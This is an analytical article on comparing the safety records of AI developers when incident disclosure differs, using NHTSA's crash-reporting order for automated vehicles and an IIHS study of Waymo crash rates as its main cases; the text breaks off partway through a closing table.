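# Comparing the Safety Records of AI Developers When Incident Disclosure Is Uneven

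## What does a developer's safety record consist of?

A developer's safety record is the public evidence of how much harm its AI systems have done in use. The company that builds a system (the developer) may not be the organisation that puts it to use (the deployer), so one accident can enter both their records. For most AI products, the evidence consists largely of reported incidents, such as a crash, a leak of private data or a chatbot conversation that encouraged self-harm. Outsiders have little else to start from, so the obvious way for them to compare two developers is to count each one's reported incidents.

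Incident counts can be badly misleading. The developer with the most reported incidents may run the most dangerous systems, or it may have the most users. It may also search harder for problems and publish more of what it finds, in which case it could well be the safest. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gives a similar warning about the crash reports it collects from makers and operators of automated vehicles. Its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on conventional channels, and that a company may report more because it operates more vehicles over many more miles. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the published counts are not adjusted for either.

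### The basic terms

An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, but sources disagree about whether near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, also count. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, limits "AI incident" to events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, are "hazards". The *Editorial and Research Guide* of the AI Incident Database, a large public catalogue of AI failures, uses a broader definition that includes alleged harms and alleged near harms.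 A driverless car that stops just short of a cyclist is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definition but can be an incident in the database.

Including events that did no harm can change a count several times over. Since 2003 a national system in England has asked hospital staff to report events that harmed a patient or could have done so. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed 5.9 million of these reports in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* and found that 70.3% described events that did the patient no harm. Counting only the harmful events would cut the total by more than two-thirds.

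Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "the opportunity for harm to occur". It might be measured in miles driven for a car or conversations held for a chatbot. Dividing the number of incidents by this measure, called the denominator, gives an incident rate, such as crashes per million miles.

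The reporting threshold is the severity or type of event at which a company must report, or chooses to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a review that draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the threshold as a design choice, along with who submits the reports and whether anyone enforces the duty to report. The reporting probability is the chance that an incident ends up in the record.

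### Three factors behind a count

These terms fit together in one identity, on which most of the reasoning about safety records depends:

expected reports = exposure × true incident rate × reporting probability

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incident reports mixes three factors: how dangerous the systems are, how much people use them, and how likely incidents are to come to light. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate the same factors and make the same argument in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. If the number of reports doubles, any one of the three may have doubled.

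The statistical basis comes from earlier work on disease. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) models tuberculosis cases in Brazil. The true number of cases follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with mean λ. Here λ is the population multiplied by the disease rate, which for an AI developer corresponds to exposure multiplied by the true incident rate. Each case has a probability π of being officially recorded, independently of the others. The recorded count is therefore also Poisson, with mean πλ.

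Incident reports identify only the product of the incident rate, λ, and the probability that an incident is disclosed, π. Twelve reports are equally consistent with fifteen incidents of which four in five were disclosed and with sixty of which one in five were. More reports from the same source do not separate π from λ. That requires other information, such as a subset of cases known to be complete or an independent estimate of how many cases the reporting system misses.

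The identity treats every report as a real incident, counted once. But NHTSA requires companies to report crashes whether or not they have verified the information, and several reports may describe the same crash. The AI Incident Database records allegations without ruling on them. Counts can therefore be too high as well as too low. The identity also uses a single reporting probability, although a death is much harder to overlook than minor damage, so it works best when applied to one kind of incident at a time.

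### How an incident gets into the record

An incident must be detected, classified as reportable, and disclosed before an outsider can count it. The reporting probability is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each calculated only among incidents that passed any earlier steps.

Modest losses at each stage of reporting compound quickly. Epidemiologists draw the same process as a pyramid, with all infections at the base and officially reported cases at the tip. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those see a doctor, and the system reports 55% of those cases. Each share is above half, but together they leave only about 30% of infections reported, so 1,000 reported cases represent roughly 3,400 infections.

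Whether an AI developer learns of an incident depends heavily on the product. Robotaxis typically carry many sensors and record a crash in detail. Cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises, are usually privately owned, and NHTSA notes that the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Harm from a chatbot may occur hours after the conversation, where the developer cannot see it.

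Which crashes enter a safety record depends on the reporting threshold. NHTSA's rules require a report when a crash involving a self-driving vehicle causes enough property damage, but a Level 2 crash must involve something more serious, such as a death, an air bag deployment or a trip to hospital. We can treat a minor Level 2 collision either as outside the definition of an incident or as an incident that cannot enter this record. The arithmetic is the same either way, as long as we apply the same definition to both companies.

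Disclosure is the part of the safety record that depends most on the developer's own choices. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident databases usually lack the sensitive material that would explain a failure, such as an AI agent's reasoning trace, because nobody is required to share it. Companies seldom volunteer even that an incident happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Those incidents are known because someone else revealed them, which is a reason to suspect that others remain unknown.

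### A worked example

Suppose that developer A and developer B sell similar products. The figures are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (units of use) | 100 million | 20 million |
| True incidents per million units | 1 | 3 |
| True incidents | 100 | 60 |
| Reporting probability | 80% | 20% |
| Reports | 80 | 12 |
| Reports per million units | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each use of B's product is three times as likely to end in an incident as a use of A's. But B looks much safer to an outsider who counts reports, because it has 12 and A has 80. Adjusting for use still puts B ahead, at 0.6 reports per million uses against 0.8 for A. Both comparisons leave out the incidents kept from the public, of which B has 48 and A has only 20, even though A's product gets five times the use.

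B's 20% disclosure rate need not involve deceit. A developer would disclose 20% of its incidents if it detected half of them, judged half of those reportable and disclosed four-fifths of the reportable ones.

In this example, the denominator removed the effect of A's larger size but not the effect of the difference in reporting. In general, the ratio of two developers' reports per unit equals the ratio of their true rates multiplied by the ratio of their reporting probabilities. B is three times as dangerous as A, but A is four times as likely to report an incident, so A has more reports per unit. If A had reported 60% of its incidents, the two would have tied. If both had reported the same share of their incidents, the comparison would have ranked them correctly, even if that share was incomplete and unknown.

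Twelve is a small number, and chance alone could easily have made it nine or fifteen. Ten times as much use of both products would produce about 800 reports against 120, which would reduce the relative effect of chance, but the comparison would still be wrong. The remaining error is called surveillance bias, in which developers who look harder for incidents find more of them and so appear less safe.

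Hospital regulators had a denominator, but the problem persisted. Howell and colleagues studied incident reports per 100 admissions, a figure that the regulator of English hospitals was already using in its assessments. They found no association between a hospital's reporting rate and its risk-adjusted death rate (correlation −0.01). Reporting rates were somewhat higher where staff said that the hospital encouraged reporting (0.26) and somewhat lower where staff said that it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These last two correlations are weak, and deaths are a crude measure of safety, so the study does not prove that reporting rates contain no information about hospital safety. But it gives good reason not to rank hospitals by them, and Howell and colleagues advise against using them to assess safety.

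### Three questions that call for different evidence

People who ask whether an AI developer is "safe" may want to know whether its system is safer than what it replaces, such as a human driver, whether developer A is safer than developer B, or whether one developer is improving. A developer can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. Suppose the human alternative to A's and B's products caused five incidents per million uses. Both products would be safer than the alternative, and A would still be safer than B. But if B's rate had been six per million the year before and A's had been 0.5, B would be improving and A would be getting worse.

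Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that evaluators should start with the claim someone wants to make and only then ask what data could support it. Analysts commonly start instead with whatever data a regulator publishes and stretch it to support a claim.

Comparing a system with what it replaces requires a record of the older method that covers the same kinds of incident in the same conditions. The comparison must also account for the probability that a human driver's crash is reported, just as it does for the company's crashes. Comparing two developers is usually harder for an outsider, because it requires exposure figures from both, some assurance that they report incidents in the same way, and operating conditions similar enough for a unit of use to be comparable. Lin and colleagues observe that companies testing driverless cars in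 California choose different vehicles, routes and environments, so their figures reflect those choices as well as the quality of the system.

Whether one developer is improving is often the easiest of these questions to answer. If a company reports the same share of its incidents each year, that share cancels out when one year's rate is divided by another's, so nobody needs to know what it is. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this property. Their main case covers US chatbot use as a whole, not a single company, and looks at conversations in which people seek support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts. They estimate that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7, while harm per conversation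 fell by nearly half. The estimate relies on figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT, which the researchers extended to every other chatbot. When they allowed for rough uncertainty in their inputs, they found only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell.

Adjusting incident counts for exposure can also produce a trend too weak to rely on. Abraham and colleagues found that incident counts for autonomous vehicles were flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles declined. They took this as a sign that the counts reflected growing deployment rather than growing risk. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

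Reporting biases no longer cancel out when reporting habits change. English hospitals submitted 66,931 incident reports between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone. The reporting system was new and its use spread, so the increase doesn't show that care became that much more dangerous. Reporting rules can also change. In 2025 NHTSA added a property-damage threshold for the less severe crashes of self-driving vehicles, and a drop in reports after that date may be partly due to the new rule.

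Outsiders rely mostly on three sources of evidence. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, which makes road vehicles the best-documented case. Public databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, collect incidents involving all kinds of AI, mostly from the press. AI labs also publish reports on the misuse and failures they find in their own products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, cautions that the numbers in these reports depend partly on how much the company has invested in detection.

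## What do the mandated crash reports for driverless vehicles record?

NHTSA's Standing General Order legally requires the companies it names to submit crash reports. NHTSA first served the order on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026 the list had 106 names, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice seeking permission to keep collecting the reports. The list includes carmakers, robotaxi operators, chip makers and software firms. Car owners and companies not on the list have no duty to report under the order.

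NHTSA collects the reports mainly to find defects. If a fault in the driving system appears to have caused a crash, the agency can investigate and may seek a recall. For that purpose, it needs to hear about serious crashes quickly. It has less need to know how many miles a company's cars drove without crashing, and the order does not require companies to report it.

### Which crashes companies must report

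NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect on June 16, 2025. Whether a company must report a crash depends on the driving system, when it was in use, what happened, what the company knows and how bad the outcome was.

The order covers vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance. It applies to companies that made the vehicle or the system, or that were operating the vehicle with an ADS. A prototype counts as an ADS even if an employee sits behind the wheel ready to take over, so the ADS data include crashes from both supervised test drives and fully driverless rides.

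A crash must be reported only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. A driver's attempt to switch the system on counts too, even if it didn't engage. NHTSA says the 30 seconds allow for the time it takes to transfer control between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about which is in control. The drawback is that the reports include some crashes in which a human was driving at impact.

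A "crash" is any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property, on a public road, that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle can be involved without hitting anything, for example if a robotaxi brakes suddenly and contributes to a collision between two other cars. The order does not cover near misses, because there has to be an impact. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes how cars run by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Waymo had a crash to report only if one of those cars hit something or contributed to a collision.

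A company must report a crash only if it has "notice" of it, a term NHTSA defines broadly. Data from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit and a news story all count as notice, whether or not the company has checked the facts. The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice, which may be long after the crash.

The last test is severity, and here the two kinds of system part ways.

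| Outcome of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, where the company's vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |
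| Other crashes with only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | No report | No report |

Monthly reports are due on the fifteenth of the following month. If a company receives important new information after filing a five-day report, it must update that report on the same schedule.

The five-day criteria apply to everyone in the crash. If a robotaxi bumps another car and only the other car's air bag goes off, the robotaxi company has five days to report it. Fault makes no difference, so a company must report a crash in which a drunk driver hit its parked robotaxi if the damage was expensive enough. An injury that doesn't lead to a hospital trip doesn't by itself make a crash reportable.

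These thresholds strongly affect the totals. NHTSA expects about 5,425 ADS reports a year from 67 companies and 3,704 Level 2 reports from 43, although millions of cars have Level 2 systems. About 2,615 of the ADS reports will concern crashes too minor for a Level 2 maker to have to report. The totals therefore can't be used to judge which technology is safer.

### How the 2025 amendment broke the series

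NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, required companies to file through an online portal but changed little about their duties. The second took effect in May 2023. It added a five-day report for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged", according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023).

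The third amendment, in force since June 2025, changed the counts most. Previously, ADS companies had to report a crash with any property damage. If a crash causes nothing worse than $1,000 of property damage, they now have to report it only if their vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved. NHTSA wanted to filter out many of the cases in which another driver runs into a stationary car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that robotaxis are usually not the striking vehicle in their crashes, so the new rule could remove many reports without any change in how the cars drive. The amendment also ended the requirement to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed.

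Other changes affect the number of reports filed more than the number of crashes recorded. Two companies responsible for the same vehicle, such as its manufacturer and the maker of its software, used to have to report the same crash separately. Now one report is generally enough, unless the companies have different information. Companies with nothing to report in a given month also no longer have to file a report saying so. As a result, an outsider who sees no reports from a company can no longer tell from the filings whether it had no reportable crashes or failed to file.

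NHTSA also changed its charts to sort crashes by the system engaged before the crash, rather than by the system the vehicle was equipped with. Companies had sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the records.

An analyst who wants a consistent series could try to apply the 2025 criteria to the older crashes, but would need to know how much damage each one caused. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, has read many of the companies' descriptions. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) complained that "minor damage" sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes a broken rear windshield.

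The $1,000 threshold is also easier to reach for some vehicles than for others. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, points out that damage from a minor collision can cost more than that to repair if the car has expensive sensors. Two robotaxis could be hit at the same speed and in the same place, and only the crash involving the one with costlier equipment on its bumper would have to be reported.

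### Why the same duties produce unequal data

Companies with the same reporting duties can still report very different shares of their crashes, because they only have to report what they learn about. A carmaker may depend on customers' complaints, and a customer may not mention that Level 2 assistance was on. If the car didn't record this, the carmaker may have no way to know that the crash is reportable. The order doesn't require it to investigate further.

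Ford was slow to learn of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) cites a federal investigation of them. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, two weeks later from a social media post. It learned of the second, in Philadelphia, after a month, when investigators got in touch. Ford received data from its cars and used it to evaluate the system, but it had not designed that data link to transmit crash information. Since Ford took weeks to learn of two fatal crashes, it and other carmakers with similar technology have probably missed less serious crashes altogether.

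Carmakers also have little incentive to build better crash detection, since it would raise their reported crash counts. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any manufacturer that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to identify and report their crashes. NHTSA kept its existing definition of notice, replying that it already covers information from any source, not only data sent by the car. That is true, but the objection is about information that a company could collect and chooses not to.

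Duplicate records, by contrast, inflate the counts. Each update to a report produces a new version, and more than one company may report the same crash. NHTSA assigns an identifier to link records of the same crash, but it can be missing or wrong when, for example, a company mistypes the vehicle's identification number. To address this, IIHS asked for a single up-to-date record of each crash. In the study behind its letter, its researchers discarded 25% of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there had been no crash. They judged 78% of the remaining crashes less severe than those that people typically report to the police, which left about one in six of the unique records for comparison.

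Companies can also keep three fields of a report from the public by claiming that they contain confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, a written description of the crash. NHTSA withholds the information while it considers a properly filed claim. The narrative matters most to outsiders because it is often the only way to tell whether a robotaxi hit a car or was stopped at a red light when the car hit it. Tesla, for example, has redacted the narratives of robotaxi crashes.

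Such redactions don't change the number of reports, but when a company withholds its narratives, outsiders can't separate its trivial crashes from its serious ones, or the crashes it caused from those it didn't. Researchers can make both distinctions for a competitor that publishes its narratives.

### Incomplete and late reports

All this assumes that companies follow the rules. A company that fails to report on time, fully and truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The penalties in the best-known case were far smaller.

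On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million under a consent order. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

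The fact that mattered most for safety was that the car had moved off with a person underneath it, dragging them. The crash would have counted as one report whether or not Cruise mentioned this. Even accurate crash totals can't reveal this kind of failure, and readers of the narrative can't learn of it if the company leaves it out.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. The rules at the time generally required a report within one or five days of notice. Tesla told the regulator that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault. It had sent many of the late reports in a single batch. If an analyst sorts reports by filing date, such a batch makes a company look unusually safe for several months and then unusually dangerous. Sorting them by the month of the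 crash removes the spike, but the latest months will still look safer than they were until the missing reports arrive.

It is hard to say how common such failures are. NHTSA compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, which tend to reveal an unreported fatal crash more readily than an unreported minor one. Several people have urged NHTSA to require independent verification. It declined in May 2026, saying that this would delay the reports and add to the companies' work, and that it can investigate when something looks wrong. That is a reasonable choice for a system meant to give early warning, but it means the completeness of the public data depends largely on the companies.

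### The 2026 dispute over mileage

Under US law, NHTSA needs periodic approval from the White House budget office to collect information from companies. In March 2026 it requested a three-year extension and invited comments. It received fourteen comments, four from one person. Most supported an extension, but commenters disagreed sharply about what the reports should contain.

IIHS made the most direct request for data that would allow comparisons. It asked NHTSA to require every company to report its fleet's mileage each month, by location, and to stop companies from redacting entire narratives. It also wanted each record to show which reporting rule applied and which level of automation was in use just before impact. IIHS argued that these changes need not increase the total reporting burden, because companies would file far fewer full reports if NHTSA required them only for crashes that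 a human driver would report to the police. Companies could use a shorter form for minor crashes that might still reveal a defect.

In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, William Marsh (2026), who runs a company called Robo Shepherd, suggested replacing the term "crash" with separate categories for safety incidents, the performance of protective features such as air bags, and collisions that the system avoided. Under his proposal, NHTSA would publish the results as miles per event, counting only miles driven with the system engaged. It would break the results down by four types of road network and three types of weather, so that an airport shuttle on a fixed route would not be compared with a robotaxi in heavy snow.

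Marsh's breakdown would make comparisons fairer, but his definition of a safety incident could undo the gain. It includes only events that the driving system contributed to, failed to prevent or could have mitigated. The company would be the first to make that judgment, and a company that judged its own software generously would report fewer incidents and score better. NHTSA said it kept its broad definition of a crash because it limits the need for subjective judgments.

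The carmakers' association asked NHTSA to require fewer reports by dropping Level 2 systems from the order, excluding minor property damage and shortening the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with a United Nations regulation. It argued that the hours spent on filed reports greatly understate the work, because companies must examine every crash they hear about to find the reportable ones. Carmakers sent NHTSA about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022 under a separate program. The association also said that crash data without vehicle numbers or mileage have little analytical value. IIHS would agree, but it concluded that NHTSA should collect the mileage.

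NHTSA left the order as it was. In its May 2026 reply, the agency called the order "an early-warning mechanism" for safety defects and said the order was not currently designed to support normalized, "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It said that adding mileage would alter the program's focus and burdens, and that it could always ask a company for mileage during an investigation. It refused to drop Level 2 systems because reports on them had informed numerous investigations. It also rejected the idea of collecting reports of near misses.

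There is a good case for NHTSA's position if its only aim is to find defects, because crash reports can reveal a pattern without mileage data. On May 6, 2026, for example, it opened an investigation of the robotaxi developer Avride, based on video footage and on crash reports that the company had filed under the order. Inside Global Tech (2026) quotes the regulator's finding that each crash involved the system's competence at changing lanes, responding to other vehicles in or entering its lane, or responding to stationary objects partly blocking the lane.

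The argument about burden is weaker, at least for robotaxis. NHTSA did not estimate the extra work. If all 67 ADS companies filed a mileage return every month, and each return took two hours, which is NHTSA's estimate for a full crash report, that would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8%, to the 19,208 hours that NHTSA estimates for the whole program. That estimate had just fallen by about 12,000 hours, largely because of the 2025 amendment. Breaking mileage down by location might take longer, but robotaxi companies presumably already know where their cars have driven.

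Mileage is harder to report for Level 2 systems. The relevant denominator is the distance driven with the system on, which a carmaker may not know if its cars send back little data. Requiring the figure could mean redesigning the cars' data links. NHTSA could have asked only ADS companies for mileage, just as it already asks only them to report minor crashes, but it did not discuss that option in its reply.

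NHTSA uses the reports to spot individual defects and, it says, to understand emerging crash trends. One of its reasons for keeping the 30-second window was that changing it would make trends harder to compare with those under earlier versions of the order. The number of crashes may rise only because the fleet has grown, so NHTSA needs mileage to interpret trends too. It can demand mileage figures from a company under investigation, but outsiders have to rely on what each company chooses to publish.

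Even with mileage, the reports would not be ready for ranking companies. A similar problem arose in California, which from the mid-2010s required companies testing self-driving cars to report their annual mileage and disengagements, the times when the car or its test driver switched off the automated mode because of a failure or for safety. Journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement. But companies used their own judgment about which disengagements to report, and they chose where to test. A company could improve its ranking by driving on quiet suburban streets, or by telling its test drivers to intervene less often, which would make the testing more dangerous. Disengagements also aren't harms in themselves, and one may just mean that a cautious test driver did the job well.

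### The planned permanent rule

The third amendment runs for three years from April 24, 2025, so the duty to report will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces it. NHTSA plans to write the order into permanent regulations, which would require a formal proposal and another round of public comment. IIHS and others could raise the issue of mileage again then. NHTSA has said it will reconsider the 30-second window as part of that work.

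Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a law firm's review of the plans published on July 7, 2026, still lists the rule as a forthcoming proposal that would largely codify the existing order. An earlier Sidley review noted that the proposal might also expand what companies have to report. It is unclear whether that could include mileage, and NHTSA's reply in May gives little reason to expect it.

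A second planned rule could eventually matter more for comparisons. NHTSA wants to develop tests of how well automated vehicles handle particular driving tasks and, according to the entry on the Office of Management and Budget's website, will also identify metrics to track safety outcomes. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in July that officials aim to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. Sidley doubts they will, since NHTSA has not yet even proposed the rule.

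## How is a crash count turned into a comparable rate?

An analyst needs a company's driverless mileage to turn its crash count into a rate, and Waymo is the only US robotaxi company that publishes detailed figures for it. *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, used those figures to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas, and found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile. Most of the study's work went into making "crash" mean the same thing for a robotaxi as for a human driver.

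### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The study started with the reports on automated driving systems that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024.

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Federal records | 1,692 |
| After merging records of the same event | 977 |
| After removing events that were not public-road crashes with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Judged reportable, or possibly reportable, to the police | 159 |
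| Of these, crashes involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

Many of the duplicates were double filings, such as the second report that General Motors filed on each Cruise crash. The next step removed 239 events, some for more than one reason: 88 did not happen on a public road, 107 happened while a human was driving, and 76 were not really crashes (for example, a car ran over small debris). Two more had incomplete narratives. The last step was necessary because Waymo publishes mileage only for cars without a human driver.

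The cut from 736 to 159 depended on judgment. Police databases contain only reported crashes, whereas robotaxi companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact that caused damage. The researchers therefore read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors or company name on it.

A broken sensor raises repair costs and may also leave a car unable to drive itself, so towing is a poor measure of severity too. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed the same federal data up to 2026 and found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Yet the automated vehicle was usually the one hit. Jang attributes this to fleet operators collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

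Teoh and colleagues looked instead at the type of impact, the damage, the likely reason for any tow and the injuries. They always treated a crash as reportable if an air bag had deployed. They considered an injury unlikely to have led to a police report if the person complained of pain but left the scene. If two of the three researchers agreed on a case, that decision stood, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They rated 80 crashes as reportable and 79 as maybe reportable, and counted both.

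### How much depends on the judgment

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles in the study period, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 68% lower than the human rate.

The study's tables also show what happens if the line is drawn elsewhere.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for humans |
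|---|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The cars and the miles are the same in every row. The first row is not a fair comparison, because it compares every robotaxi scrape with only the human crashes reported to police. But an analyst would get this result by dividing the federal crash count by Waymo's mileage and looking up a human crash rate for comparison.

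The coding would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo would need about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, which would mean the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 (45%) of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they coded "no".

Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the federal data. These signs appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. The pattern suggests that the coding was consistent, but it doesn't support their inference that they had counted too many crashes as reportable. The "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with some police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. That total doesn't show that they counted too few either, because police may take more interest in a robotaxi's minor collision than in anyone else's.

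Jang had a language model apply a similar written rule to the narratives. On a sample restricted to match the IIHS study's, the model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 1.6 per million miles, 61% below the human rate.

Narratives can also be incomplete. In Jang's data, the model classed 17.9% of crashes with an air bag deployment as not reportable because the narrative didn't mention the air bag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by using the separate air bag field, but they still relied on the companies' descriptions to judge how bad the damage was.

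### What the city results show

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 4% higher.

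Waymo's rate was somewhat higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but most of the gap between 35% and 76% comes from the human rate, which was only about half as high in San Francisco. Such a low human rate seems odd for a dense, hilly city. One reason may be that it covers the whole San Francisco urbanized area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly within San Francisco itself.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), by Waymo employees Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, gives a human rate for San Francisco County alone. That rate is 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles, well over twice the IIHS figure. The Waymo rate that IIHS calculated would be 73% below this benchmark, in line with Phoenix and Los Angeles. The county figure also differs from the IIHS human rate because it is for 2022 and includes only passenger vehicles. Still, the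 choice of boundary seems to matter more here than anything about Waymo's driving.

The human crash count for Phoenix may be off in the other direction. Arizona police reports cover crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the Phoenix count probably includes more minor crashes.

The overall figure could also be misleading if Waymo did most of its driving in cities where people crash often. The 4.06 average weights each city by human mileage, so Los Angeles counts for about 41% of it, although Waymo did only 10% of its driving there. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's mileage instead gives 3.84, and Waymo's rate is 67% lower than that, so the mix of cities hardly matters in this case.

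### Correcting for unreported human crashes

The count of human drivers' crashes is incomplete. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release for the study. Some drivers don't report a crash because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums. Robotaxi companies detect and report a far larger share of their crashes, and this difference, called surveillance bias, makes human drivers look safer than they are.

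Researchers can correct for it by removing minor crashes from the robotaxi's total, as IIHS did, or by adding estimated unreported crashes to the human total. Kusano and colleagues added them. They used a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, which means that the recorded crashes are 68% of the true number. Dividing by 0.68 raised their human rate from 1.92 to about 2.80 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 0.41, so the correction increased its apparent advantage from 79% to 85%. (The version later published in a journal put the reduction at 80%.)

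The estimate is national, drawn from police and insurance data and a telephone survey, and people in San Francisco may report more or fewer of their crashes than people in Phoenix. The uncertainty is far greater for minor damage. Kusano and colleagues listed two human rates for crashes of any severity in San Francisco. Corrected police data gave 10.5 per million miles, and a study of ride-hail drivers whose cars carried recording equipment gave 64.9. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the study behind the higher figure for making some "non-conservative assumptions". The two rates differ by a factor of six, so a robotaxi can look dangerous or safe depending on which one the analyst picks. Kusano and colleagues called their own comparison of minor crashes inconclusive.

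### Which way the remaining biases push

The IIHS comparison has several other imperfections, and they don't all favour the same side.

| Feature of the comparison | Effect on Waymo's apparent advantage |
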